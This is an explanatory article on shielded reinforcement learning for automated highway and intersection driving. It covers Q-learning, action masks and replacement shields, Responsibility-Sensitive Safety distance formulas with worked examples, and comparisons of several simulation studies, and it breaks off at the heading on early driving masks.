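# Shielded reinforcement learning for autonomous driving decisions

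## Learned driving decisions and the job of a shield

An automated car must repeatedly decide what to do next, such as whether to stay behind a lorry, pass it, or make room for a van coming off the ramp. Engineers long wrote rules for these decisions, such as a minimum gap for changing lanes. Reinforcement learning replaces those rules with trial and error, usually in a simulator. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase its rewards. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps the observed traffic situation to an action. A good policy can outperform the rules it replaces, but it consists of many thousands of numbers, and nobody can rule out a bad choice by reading them. A shield is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

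For example, a learned policy might be driving a car in the right lane of a two-lane highway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car's top speed. Researchers call this car the ego vehicle. A lorry 40 metres ahead is travelling at 22 m/s, and in the left lane, 15 metres back, another car is approaching at 30 m/s. Every half second the policy picks one of five actions: faster, keep speed, slower, left or right. These are tactical actions, short driving decisions that a lower-level controller turns into throttle and steering. The same five form the standard action set of highway-env, a small open-source driving simulator. According to *Actions*, a page of Farama's highway-env documentation, an unavailable action, such as a move right from the rightmost lane, has the same effect as keeping speed.

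A lane change takes longer than the interval between driving decisions. In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) simulated a truck with a trailer, and its lane changes took two to three seconds. At two decisions per second, four to six decisions come due before the vehicle has settled in the new lane, so a check on a decision to move left has to look more than half a second ahead.

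### The decision as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Hoel and colleagues represented a state as a list of 27 numbers. Three described the truck's own speed and whether there was a lane to its left and to its right; the other 24 gave the relative position, relative speed and lane of eight surrounding vehicles. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Traffic satisfies this only roughly, because the 27 numbers can be the same whether the driver behind is about to brake or about to accelerate.

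Their reward was simple. Each second the truck earned up to 1 point, in proportion to the distance it covered. A lane change cost 1 point. A collision, or leaving the road, cost 10 points and ended the episode (one simulated drive), and coming within 4.8 metres of another vehicle also cost 10. Training aims at the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With their γ of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.

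### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the return that the car can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The right values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ in that next state. Once the values are known, the policy is easy to state: take the action with the highest Q.

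There are too many traffic situations to list in a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. In the highway scene, the network might output 71 for faster, 87 for keep speed, 86 for slower, 92 for left and 87 for right. The car moves left because that action has the highest value. Half a second later, it has earned 1 point for distance and lost 1 for the lane change, for a reward of 0, and the best value in the new state is 94. The training target for "left" is therefore 0 + 0.99 × 94, or about 93. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between 93 and the old estimate of 92. If the car had crashed, there would be no next state, and the target would be −10.

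Two additions keep training stable. The program stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. Hoel and colleagues also used Double DQN, a variant that picks the best next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the older copy, because simply using the older copy's highest value tends to overestimate.

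The maximum over actions appears both in the car's choice of action and in the training target, which assumes the best next action. A shield that rules out "left" can remove it from either maximum or from both.

### Why a collision penalty does not rule out collisions

The most common way to teach safety is through the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest form as a hand-chosen negative number for a collision and zero otherwise. A near miss therefore gets the same reward as passing at a safe distance.

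The first problem is that the learner has to experience collisions to learn about them. DQN training usually follows an ε-greedy rule, in which the car takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. Hoel and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps. Even after that, one decision in ten was random, and for one of their two agents the random action could be full braking, which does no harm in a simulator.

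Perfect training would not remove the problem, because a policy that maximises expected return will accept some risk of a collision in exchange for enough speed. Suppose the ego vehicle could only follow the lorry forever or change lanes once and then drive at full speed forever. With the reward above, following earns 22/25 = 0.88 per decision, for a return of 88. Driving at full speed returns 100, less 1 for the lane change. If the change ends in a collision with probability p, its expected return is 99(1 − p) − 10p, which exceeds 88 for any p below about 10%. The optimal policy would therefore change lanes even with a one-in-eleven chance of a crash. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the accepted risk to 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes a penalty of about 11 million, which makes the small differences in speed that the network should also learn almost negligible. In real traffic, a better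 gap may open a few seconds later, so the optimal policy would accept less risk, but it would still trade some safety for speed.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made a similar calculation for published reward functions. Nine gave enough detail. Seven of the nine rated a drive that crashes halfway above a car that stays parked. None demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would still have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where nobody should expect road standards.)

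Knox and colleagues note that with a large penalty, a half-trained policy can correctly learn that it drives too badly for driving to be worthwhile, and training then stalls with a car that never moves. In a mild case from the truck study, the agent that controlled only lane changes stayed in its lane almost all the time early in training. It had no collisions but spent its drives stuck behind slower vehicles, and it took about 600,000 steps to overtake as well as the rule-based reference. Negative rewards can also cause the opposite failure. According to Farama's *Rewards*, highway-env forbids them because they can make an early crash score better than continuing a bad episode.

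Unsafe decisions can also come from plain errors in learning. Hoel and colleagues trained two networks of different design to control both speed and lane, using the same reward and algorithm. One had no collisions in 1,000 test drives of 800 metres each, though that total distance is too short to learn much about rare crashes. The other collided in 14% of its drives, and training it for 20 million steps did not help. Both networks had the same penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why only the first avoided collisions. Hoel and colleagues note that functional safety is hard to guarantee for a learned decision function, and that developers commonly put a safety layer underneath it.

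### What a shield does and where it sits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the shield into reinforcement learning from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. They put the shield in one of two positions.

A shield can work as an action mask, removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses from the rest. It can also work by action replacement, letting the policy choose freely and substituting a safe action only if the choice fails the check. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call them pre-shield and post-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*.

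If the shield classifies "left" as unsafe in the highway scene because a car is coming up behind, a mask removes that action, which has a Q-value of 92, and the car keeps its speed, the action valued at 87. With replacement, the policy still selects "left", and the fallback determines what the car does instead. Pranger and Könighofer list three fallbacks: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest computed risk, and the safe action with the highest Q-value. With the third, a trained DQN drives exactly as it would under a mask. Masking and replacement differ more during training and in what they require. A mask needs a learning algorithm that accepts one, while replacement can be added to a policy that somebody else trained. Both also need a rule for states in which no action passes the shield. Pranger and Könighofer's mask then allows the least risky action; other designs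 hand over to a backup controller that brakes or follows the lane.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before learning starts. The designer writes down what must never happen, using a formal language called temporal logic, and supplies a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave. An algorithm treats these as a game in which the surroundings make the worst move the model allows, and finds every state from which the car can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if it leads to such a state whatever the surroundings do next. A car heading for a cliff therefore has to brake well before the edge. Given the model, the shield forbids no more than it must. The guarantee ends if the surroundings do something the model excludes, because the construction counts the game as won at that point.

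Their driving experiment was a toy problem in which a car circled a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The car had to avoid the walls, and the shield's input recorded on which side a wall was closer than 60 pixels. The shielded DQN never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run.

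This setting is much simpler than traffic. A car with those limits turns in a circle of about 23 pixels' radius, so a warning at 60 pixels leaves plenty of room. The walls don't move, the car's position is known exactly, and there are no other road users. On a highway, whether "left" is safe depends on what another driver does in the next three seconds, so the designer has to include some limit on that driver's behaviour in the model. Kinds of shield differ mostly in how they handle this limit.

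*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is much closer to the highway scene. It uses a shield in highway-env for the same five actions on two or three lanes. The shield enforces a safe distance of 20 metres and allows no risk in its model. If that margin applied to the car 15 metres behind, the shield would rule out the move left. A fixed distance ignores speed, which the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety take into account.

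Even so, shields have spread slowly. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of software and the skill needed to write the model. Their tool mainly removes the first obstacle.

### The simulators and the cars in them

Nearly all the evidence on driving shields comes from simulation, and the other cars in a simulator largely determine how hard it is to crash. In highway-env they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv:

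acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)² ], with g = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a is the normal acceleration, b is the comfortable braking rate, s₀ is the gap at standstill, T is the time gap to the car in front, and g is the desired gap. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car settles at v₀. When the actual gap falls below g, the squared ratio grows quickly and the car brakes.

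Treiber and colleagues built the model for a single lane and designed it to be free of accidents. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead of the faster car while travelling 5 m/s slower. With the values in Farama's *Behavior*, the desired gap is about 74 metres, and the formula gives a braking rate of over 70 m/s², far more than any car can manage. Even at highway-env's limit of 6 m/s², the follower matches the ego vehicle's speed in under a second and loses only 2 metres of the gap, so the rash lane change is counted as a success. A human driver who looked at a phone for three seconds before braking would have used up all 15 metres.

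According to Farama's *Highway*, the simulator by default puts 50 such vehicles on four lanes for 40 seconds, with one decision per second. The vehicles change lanes by a companion rule, MOBIL, which forbids a change that would make the car behind in the new lane brake too hard.

SUMO simulates traffic on whole road networks. Its default car-following model is the Krauss model, with the IDM available as an option. Collision counts from studies with different SUMO settings may not be comparable. According to SUMO's *Safety*, the program by default registers a collision when a gap falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres, even if the vehicles haven't touched. It checks for collisions between vehicles on the same intersection only if the user turns that check on. The user also has to switch off SUMO's built-in safety checks before an outside policy can force a crash.

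*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simulator of the same name that renders streets in three dimensions and simulates sensors and weather. Its *Traffic Manager* module drives the other vehicles. The *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) added a generative model that varies the look of the simulator's images. CommonRoad is a collection of benchmark scenarios for motion planning, and its IDM planner plans speeds with a modified Intelligent Driver Model.

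### What studies count

The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle hits something. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports collision-free episodes separately for training and deployment, which is sensible because a shield may be active in one and absent in the other.

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car completes its task, such as a merge, in the time allowed. It must be reported with the collision rate because a car can fail without crashing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), for example, used a shield that allowed a lane change only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, was at least 2 seconds. The car behind in the highway scene is 3 seconds away, so this rule would permit the move that a 20-metre margin forbids. With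 the shield, collisions fell below one in a thousand, and in the drives that would have ended in a crash, the car abandoned the manoeuvre instead.

Time to goal is the average duration of the successful episodes. A car that fails the hard episodes looks faster because they are left out of the average, so this metric too should be read alongside the success rate.

The intervention rate measures how often the shield overrules the policy, and it can be much higher per drive than per decision. A 40-second drive contains 80 half-second decisions, so a shield that overrules 1% of decisions at random intervenes at least once in 55% of drives.

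## Distance rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed gap between cars, such as 20 metres, is too long in a traffic jam and often too short on a highway. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead uses formulas to set minimum distances and specifies how a car must respond when a gap becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They acknowledged that no car can rule out every collision, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it. They aimed for a car that never causes a collision and compensates for reasonable mistakes by others.

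The formulas quantify five familiar rules: a driver should not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way, and should take care where the view is poor and prevent a crash if possible without causing another. They use only current positions and speeds, so a shield can evaluate them at every decision.

### The safe distance behind another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety derives its following distance from one worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to react, during which it may be accelerating, and then brakes to a standstill.

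During the response time ρ, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², where v_r is its initial speed and a its greatest acceleration. Its speed is now v_r + ρ·a, and stopping from there at a braking rate b_min takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car, with initial speed v_f and braking rate b_max, stops within v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

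The rear car must brake at b_min or harder, while b_max is the hardest braking that the designer expects of the front car. If the front car is much faster, the sum can be negative, and the required distance is then zero.

In the highway scene, a car is approaching in the left lane at 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle would move in ahead of it at 25 m/s. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15 metres while its driver reacts and reaches 31.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 124 metres to stop. The ego vehicle needs 39 metres when braking at b_max, so the required gap is about 100 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the required gap is 59 metres, which is still more than the actual gap of 15 metres.

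| Assumptions | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 m | 59 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 129 m | 83 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 108 m | 67 m |
| Front car could stop on the spot | 139 m | 98 m |

Assuming a b_min of 6 m/s² instead of 4 shortens the required distance by 41 metres. Treating the front car as a stationary obstacle would add slightly less, 39 metres. The two-second rule gives 60 metres at this speed, close to the distance for 6 m/s². When the ego vehicle is the rear car, b_min is also a commitment to brake at least that hard, so choosing 6 m/s² to shorten the gap requires a car that can do so on the road it is on and a shield that will make it do so.

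Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that choosing the parameters means balancing soundness against usefulness. A high b_max covers more of what drivers might do but produces very defensive driving. They want regulators to set the values, with separate ones for human drivers, automated cars, and wet or icy roads. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives an example set of values from the literature (0.3 s, 2, 4 and 8 m/s²), which would require 87 metres here. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for forecasting traffic, estimates braking and acceleration limits from the recent motion of surrounding vehicles, partly to make the distances less conservative. But a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard, so these estimated limits no longer describe a worst case.

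### The sideways distance and the required response

A second formula covers cars side by side. Its worst case has both cars accelerating towards each other for the response time and then braking their sideways movement. A car that drifts towards its neighbour at speed u covers

u·ρ + ½·a_lat·ρ² + (u + ρ·a_lat)²/(2·b_lat),

where a_lat and b_lat are the limits for sideways acceleration and braking. The required distance is the sum of both cars' paths plus a small margin μ, which is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

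With illustrative lateral acceleration limits of 0.2 and 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm, two cars driving straight need 16 cm between them. If one moves towards the other at 1.2 m/s, which is typical of a three-second lane change, they need 1.8 metres. Cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are 1.7 metres apart, so starting a lane change beside another car breaks the rule almost at once.

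A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances are both too short. Cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, and cars abreast are always too close lengthways, so the required response depends on which distance became too short last. If the lengthways distance did, the rear car may drive freely within its acceleration limit for the time ρ. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe or it has stopped, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the sideways distance did, both cars must stop drifting towards each other, but neither has to slow down.

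The ego vehicle in the highway scene must already respond to the lorry in this way. At 25 m/s behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s, it needs a gap of 41 metres even if it can brake at 6 m/s², but the gap is only 40 metres. RSS therefore rules out both keeping its current speed and moving left.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a duty for when the other car fails to respond. The ego vehicle then assumes that the other car will keep accelerating or braking as it is now, and looks for a way to avoid a collision by braking, steering or both. If one exists, the ego vehicle must take it, provided its response to every other car stays correct.

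### The no-collision theorem

The central result is that a rear car which always responds as required never hits the car in front, as long as that car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. The proof is by induction over time, starting with the cars at a safe distance. When the gap first becomes too short, it is still just long enough for the rear car to react and stop, because d was derived to allow this. The rear car continues the response until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short. Any later danger therefore also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to several lanes, showing that there are no collisions if every car gives the required responses.

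The proof holds no matter how the car chooses its actions while the gap is safe. A learned policy can therefore choose any action during that time, and the shield only has to enforce the required response once the gap becomes unsafe.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo shows that comparing these positions is enough if b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars have equal speeds, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

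Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle moves left and brakes at 5 m/s², and the car behind brakes at 8 m/s². The formula requires 14.9 metres, so a 15-metre gap passes. According to the formula, the rear car stops 10 cm short of the ego vehicle, but the cars would collide about 2.3 seconds after the braking began, while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues' corrected rule also computes the gap needed up to the moment when the speeds are equal, and requires the larger of the two gaps, here 17 metres.

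Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified the longitudinal case with a theorem prover. The key to their proof is that the point where the rear car could stop never lies beyond the point where the front car would stop. They also generated monitors that compare real measurements with the model while the car is driving. Such monitors matter for a shield because the proof covers only cars that behave as modeled, and a real car may deviate from the model at any moment.

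The response time ρ must also cover the wait between two checks, since a gap can become too short just after a check. The default in highway-env is one decision per second, so ρ must be at least 1 second. In the example with braking at 6 m/s², this alone raises the required distance from 59 to 83 metres.

### Checking a lane change

A lane change makes the ego vehicle the rear car of one pair and the front car of another. The shield can allow "left" only if the gap to the next car ahead in the left lane is at least d, computed with the ego vehicle as the rear car, and the gap to the next car behind in that lane is at least d, computed with the ego vehicle as the front car.

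Suppose the next car ahead in the left lane is also travelling at 30 m/s. With braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 15 metres in front and 59 behind. Including 5 metres for the vehicle itself, the opening must be 79 metres long. With braking at 4 m/s², it must be 149 metres long. Most of this space is behind the ego vehicle because it would be entering a faster lane. Openings this long are rare in dense traffic.

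The check uses the current gap, but a lane change takes several seconds. In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) address this in a conventional motion planner by checking the gap predicted for the middle of the manoeuvre, when the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking. They assume that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can until then, and they require the RSS distance at that moment. In a three-second change ahead of our faster car, the gap would shrink by 11 metres in the first half, so it would have to be about 70 metres at the start instead of 59. If the opening is too short for the RSS distances to both the car ahead and the car behind, their planner cancels the change.

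### An action mask for highway driving

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, used RSS distances as an action mask. Their policy gives each of the five usual actions a probability, and the mask sets the probability of any forbidden action to zero in both training and testing. The mask forbids accelerating when the car ahead is too close and slowing down when the car behind is too close. It also forbids a lane change if either gap in the target lane is shorter than the RSS distance times a factor above 1, which allows for the gap shrinking during the manoeuvre. The distance formula is a variant in which braking builds up gradually, for comfort.

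The researchers trained the policy in SUMO for 400 episodes of up to 200 seconds and repeated the training with five random seeds. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In the tests, traffic was lighter than in training, equally dense, or twice as dense, and in half of the conditions a trained adversary falsified the policy's observations. The shielded car had no collisions in any condition. In the densest traffic, four learned policies without the mask averaged between 0.7 and 4.2 collisions, apparently per ten drives, and between 1.6 and 9.9 with the adversary. The shielded car averaged 30.9 m/s, slightly slower than the fastest of the four at 31.7 m/s. On a highway ramp that none of the policies had trained on, the shielded car completed every merge, but the others also completed 96% to 100% without the adversary.

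It is hard to tell how much the mask contributed to this, because the shielded policy also used a new training method that made it robust against false observations, and none of the other four policies had the mask. The closest comparison, a policy with robust training but no mask, averaged 2.2 collisions in the densest traffic without the adversary, which suggests that the mask did help.

The RSS theorem does not cover this design, because the mask never enforces the required response. When the car ahead is too close, the mask removes "accelerate" but still permits keeping speed. If the car behind is also too close, it removes "decelerate", and if both neighbouring lanes are full, keeping speed is the only action left. The "decelerate" action also brakes at only 2 m/s². With b_min set to that value, the distance in the worked example would be 224 metres. A mask that uses a shorter distance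 assumes harder braking than the policy's actions provide. He et al. leave a theoretical guarantee to future research.

They also ran the trained policies on a small, slow robot vehicle in an empty 8-by-8-metre laboratory space. All five shielded policies kept the robot on a straight course under attack, while many of the other policies made it turn. Because the robot had nothing to hit, the experiment tested the policies' robustness but hardly tested the distance rule.

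### A checker for intersections

When routes cross, neither car is clearly ahead or behind, so RSS also considers priority. A car without right of way may enter a junction only if the car with right of way can stop in time. In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues used an open-source RSS library to shield a deep Q-network at a four-way intersection without signs or lights, where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. CARLA simulated the ego vehicle, and SUMO simulated up to ten others. Every tenth of a second, the network chose to drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake. The shield used action replacement, braking the car whenever the situation was dangerous by the RSS formulas and the network had not chosen to brake.

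The comparison covers 2,000 test episodes for each version of the policy, with a time limit of 60 seconds per episode. All versions in the table except the plain network also received a small reward for obeying the priority rule.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Priority violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| With priority reward | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
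| Plus a penalty for RSS danger | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| Plus forced braking | 96.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Plus penalty and forced braking | 98.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

Forced braking removed all collisions but caused time-outs in 3.6% of episodes, or 1.4% when the policy also received the penalty. The penalty alone made the policy four times as likely to crash. The penalty applied at every time step in a dangerous situation, so a car that had already crossed the stop line could reduce its total penalty by driving on instead of waiting. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a policy can still learn unsafe behavior from a sound distance rule when the rule only affects the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also builds RSS into the reward, with penalties graded by distance.

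The intersection was an easy setting for a shield that brakes. A car travelling at 5 m/s stops within about 3 metres when braking at 4 m/s², no vehicle approaches from behind at highway speed, and the other drivers all obeyed the priority rule.

### An RSS safeguard in aggressive traffic

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran a much harder test in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. The ego vehicle drove on a three-lane highway using a conventional policy, the Gipps car-following model, with one of two safeguards. One safeguard braked at 4 m/s² whenever the gap ahead fell below the RSS distance. The other, their own learned design, repeatedly simulated the next nine seconds, first under the driving policy and then with other actions. It intervened only when the gap was already shorter than the RSS distance and another action was clearly safer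 in the simulations.

The researchers made the traffic deliberately dangerous so that crashes would be frequent enough to count. The other drivers aimed for time gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and changed lanes aggressively. The researchers then estimated a crash rate for ordinary traffic by weighting each crash according to how much more or less likely its circumstances are in recorded human driving. They tested each safeguard in 15,000 drives of up to 30 seconds, about 7,200 km in all.

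| | RSS safeguard | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
| Collisions per 1,000 km, aggressive traffic | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Collisions per million km, after calibration | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

Cao and colleagues explain that the sixty-one collisions happened when cars from the next lane cut in suddenly and then braked hard. The theorem assumes that no car does this, so the collisions do not contradict it. The required distance was also at the short end of what RSS allows, because the safeguard assumed that both cars brake at 4 m/s², which matched the simulated cars. With both cars travelling at 27 m/s, the required distance was 28 metres. It would have been 73 metres if the safeguard had assumed that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s².

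The evidence that the learned safeguard prevents more collisions is weak. A difference of seven between two counts of this size could easily be due to chance, and the calibrated rates are based on the same few dozen crashes. The reduction in hard braking, from 666 events to 420, is much too large to be due to chance. The learned safeguard also had an advantage it would lose on a real road, because it predicted the other drivers with the same kind of driver model that controlled them.

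Cao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer collisions from behind. The RSS safeguard accounted only for the car ahead and braked hard about once every 11 km. At 27 m/s, a driver who keeps a time gap of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds is only 8 to 14 metres behind, so each hard stop can replace a front collision with a rear one. RSS makes the rear driver responsible for that gap, but the passengers are still in a collision.

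Shalev-Shwartz et al. considered requiring a front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected the idea because the same car might have to brake for someone ahead. Without such duties, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest. The mask from He et al. runs into this conflict because it forbids slowing down in front of a close follower.

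A car can also avoid being hit from behind by steering. In a second comparison, both safeguards could also change lanes, and the rule-based one now checked the car behind in the target lane under worst-case assumptions. It still had 66 collisions and 687 instances of hard braking. The learned safeguard had 43 collisions and 28 instances of hard braking, because it changed lanes about 340 times, compared with about 6 for the rule-based one.

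### Where the distance rule fails

The distance is only as reliable as the braking rates it assumes. Koopman and colleagues list what can weaken the ego vehicle's braking: overheating, water, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a curve that uses up part of the tyres' grip. The car ahead may also brake harder than expected, for instance because its owner has fitted sportier tyres. Most cars cannot brake at more than about 10 m/s², but nobody can guarantee that for every car. Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre. If the front car brakes on dry asphalt and the rear car reaches ice, they may collide even though both obeyed every rule.

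Using the worst-case value for every parameter would cover most of these conditions, but a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be of little use. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own parameters and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which set it is in.

Measurement errors change the calculated safe gap. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned component that estimates how much grip the car ahead has. Underestimating the grip is the dangerous error, because it makes the car ahead seem to need more distance to stop than it does. On a level road, a friction coefficient of 0.8 allows braking at about 7.8 m/s². If the estimate is 0.5 and the car ahead is travelling at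 25 m/s, the calculated gap is 24 metres too short. In the lane-change example, underestimating the approaching car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated gap by 6 to 8 metres.

Other drivers can also break the rules, and the safe distance offers only partial protection when they do. If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead, a safe gap suddenly becomes dangerous, and the required response may come too late. The duty to evade helps only if the car has room to move. *ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates critical test scenarios, treats the RSS distances as too conservative for finding the limits of what a car can survive, and replaces them with distances based on physical limits. In heavy traffic, human drivers routinely leave gaps shorter than RSS allows, so a shielded car spends much of its time among drivers who do not meet the theorem's assumptions.

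## Masking unsafe manoeuvres in deep Q-learning

A distance rule determines whether a gap is long enough, but a shield must also keep the policy from choosing an action that fails the rule. In deep Q-learning, an action mask usually does this by setting the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity before the car picks the action with the highest score.

### One decision, step by step

In the highway scene, the network gave 71 to faster, 87 to keep speed, 86 to slower, 92 to left and 87 to right. Without a mask the car moves left. A mask that uses RSS distances works through the list as follows:

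- "Right" goes, because the ego vehicle is already in the rightmost lane.
- "Faster" goes, because 25 m/s is the car's top speed.
- "Left" goes, because the car behind in that lane is 15 metres away and the rule requires at least 59.
- "Keep speed" goes, because the lorry is 40 metres ahead and the rule requires 41.

Only "slower" remains, so the car slows down, although four of the five scores were at least 86. With a fixed 20-metre margin instead of the RSS distances, "keep speed" would have stayed on the list and been chosen.

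The mask has to remove "right" even though the action looks harmless. Otherwise, the car would choose it, and highway-env would treat the impossible lane change as keeping speed.

Different rules remove different actions from the same scene:

| Rule | What it checks | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The lane must exist | Map | Right |
| Speed limit | Own speed | Faster |
| Acceleration limits | Own acceleration and how fast it changes | None |
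| Gap of at least 20 m | Distance to neighbours | Left |
| Time to collision of at least 2 s | Gap and closing speed | None |
| RSS distance | Gap, both speeds, assumed braking | Faster, keep speed, left |
| No overtaking on the right | Lane and speed of cars to the left | None |

The first three rules need only the map and the ego vehicle's motion, so they are almost never wrong. The gap, time and RSS rules depend on what another driver will do. The ban on overtaking on the right is a traffic law in countries such as Germany, and an action can break it without endangering anyone. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a 2022 mask by Rudolf and colleagues that used fuzzy logic to forbid overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic.

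### Exploration and the learning target

So far the mask only affects the execution of a trained policy. During training, with ε at 0.1 and five actions, the car also picks "left" at random in 2% of its decisions, whatever is in the left lane. At two decisions per second, that is about once every 25 seconds. Masking exploration limits the random choice to permitted actions, which prevents the crashes that can be predicted from the rules. But the training data then never show what follows a forbidden action, so the network's score for that action is extrapolated from other situations and never corrected.

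Those guesses matter because the learning target contains a maximum over the next actions. Suppose the car keeps its speed, earns 1 point, and reaches a state where the network values "left" at 94 and "slower" at 86, but the mask permits only "slower". The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 94, or about 94.1. With the mask inside the maximum, it is 1 + 0.99 × 86, or about 86.1. The 8-point difference comes from a lane change the car will not be allowed to make. Training also passes this error back to earlier states, shrinking it by only 1% per decision. Ten decisions earlier, it can still be about 7 points, enough to make the car close in on a lorry as if it could pass.

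Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, prove with a small counterexample that masking only at execution can miss the best safe policy. A traffic version of their example might start with the ego vehicle in the middle lane behind a slow car. It can move left now and overtake, for a return of 2, or stay in its lane. If it stays, it can then overtake on the right, for a return of 3, or remain stuck, for a return of 1. Ordinary Q-learning gives staying a value of 3, so the car stays. The mask then forbids overtaking on the right, and the car gets only 1. If the mask is also applied in the Q-learning target, staying has a value of 1, so the car moves left.

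Their remedy, constrained Q-learning, changes one term of the target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over permitted actions a′ only.

Leaving the mask out does little harm if the forbidden action would have caused a crash and the network trained without a mask, because the collision penalty will have lowered that action's score. It causes problems when a rule, such as a traffic law or a cautious safety distance, forbids a high-reward action. Most driving masks contain rules of this kind.

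### The first driving masks

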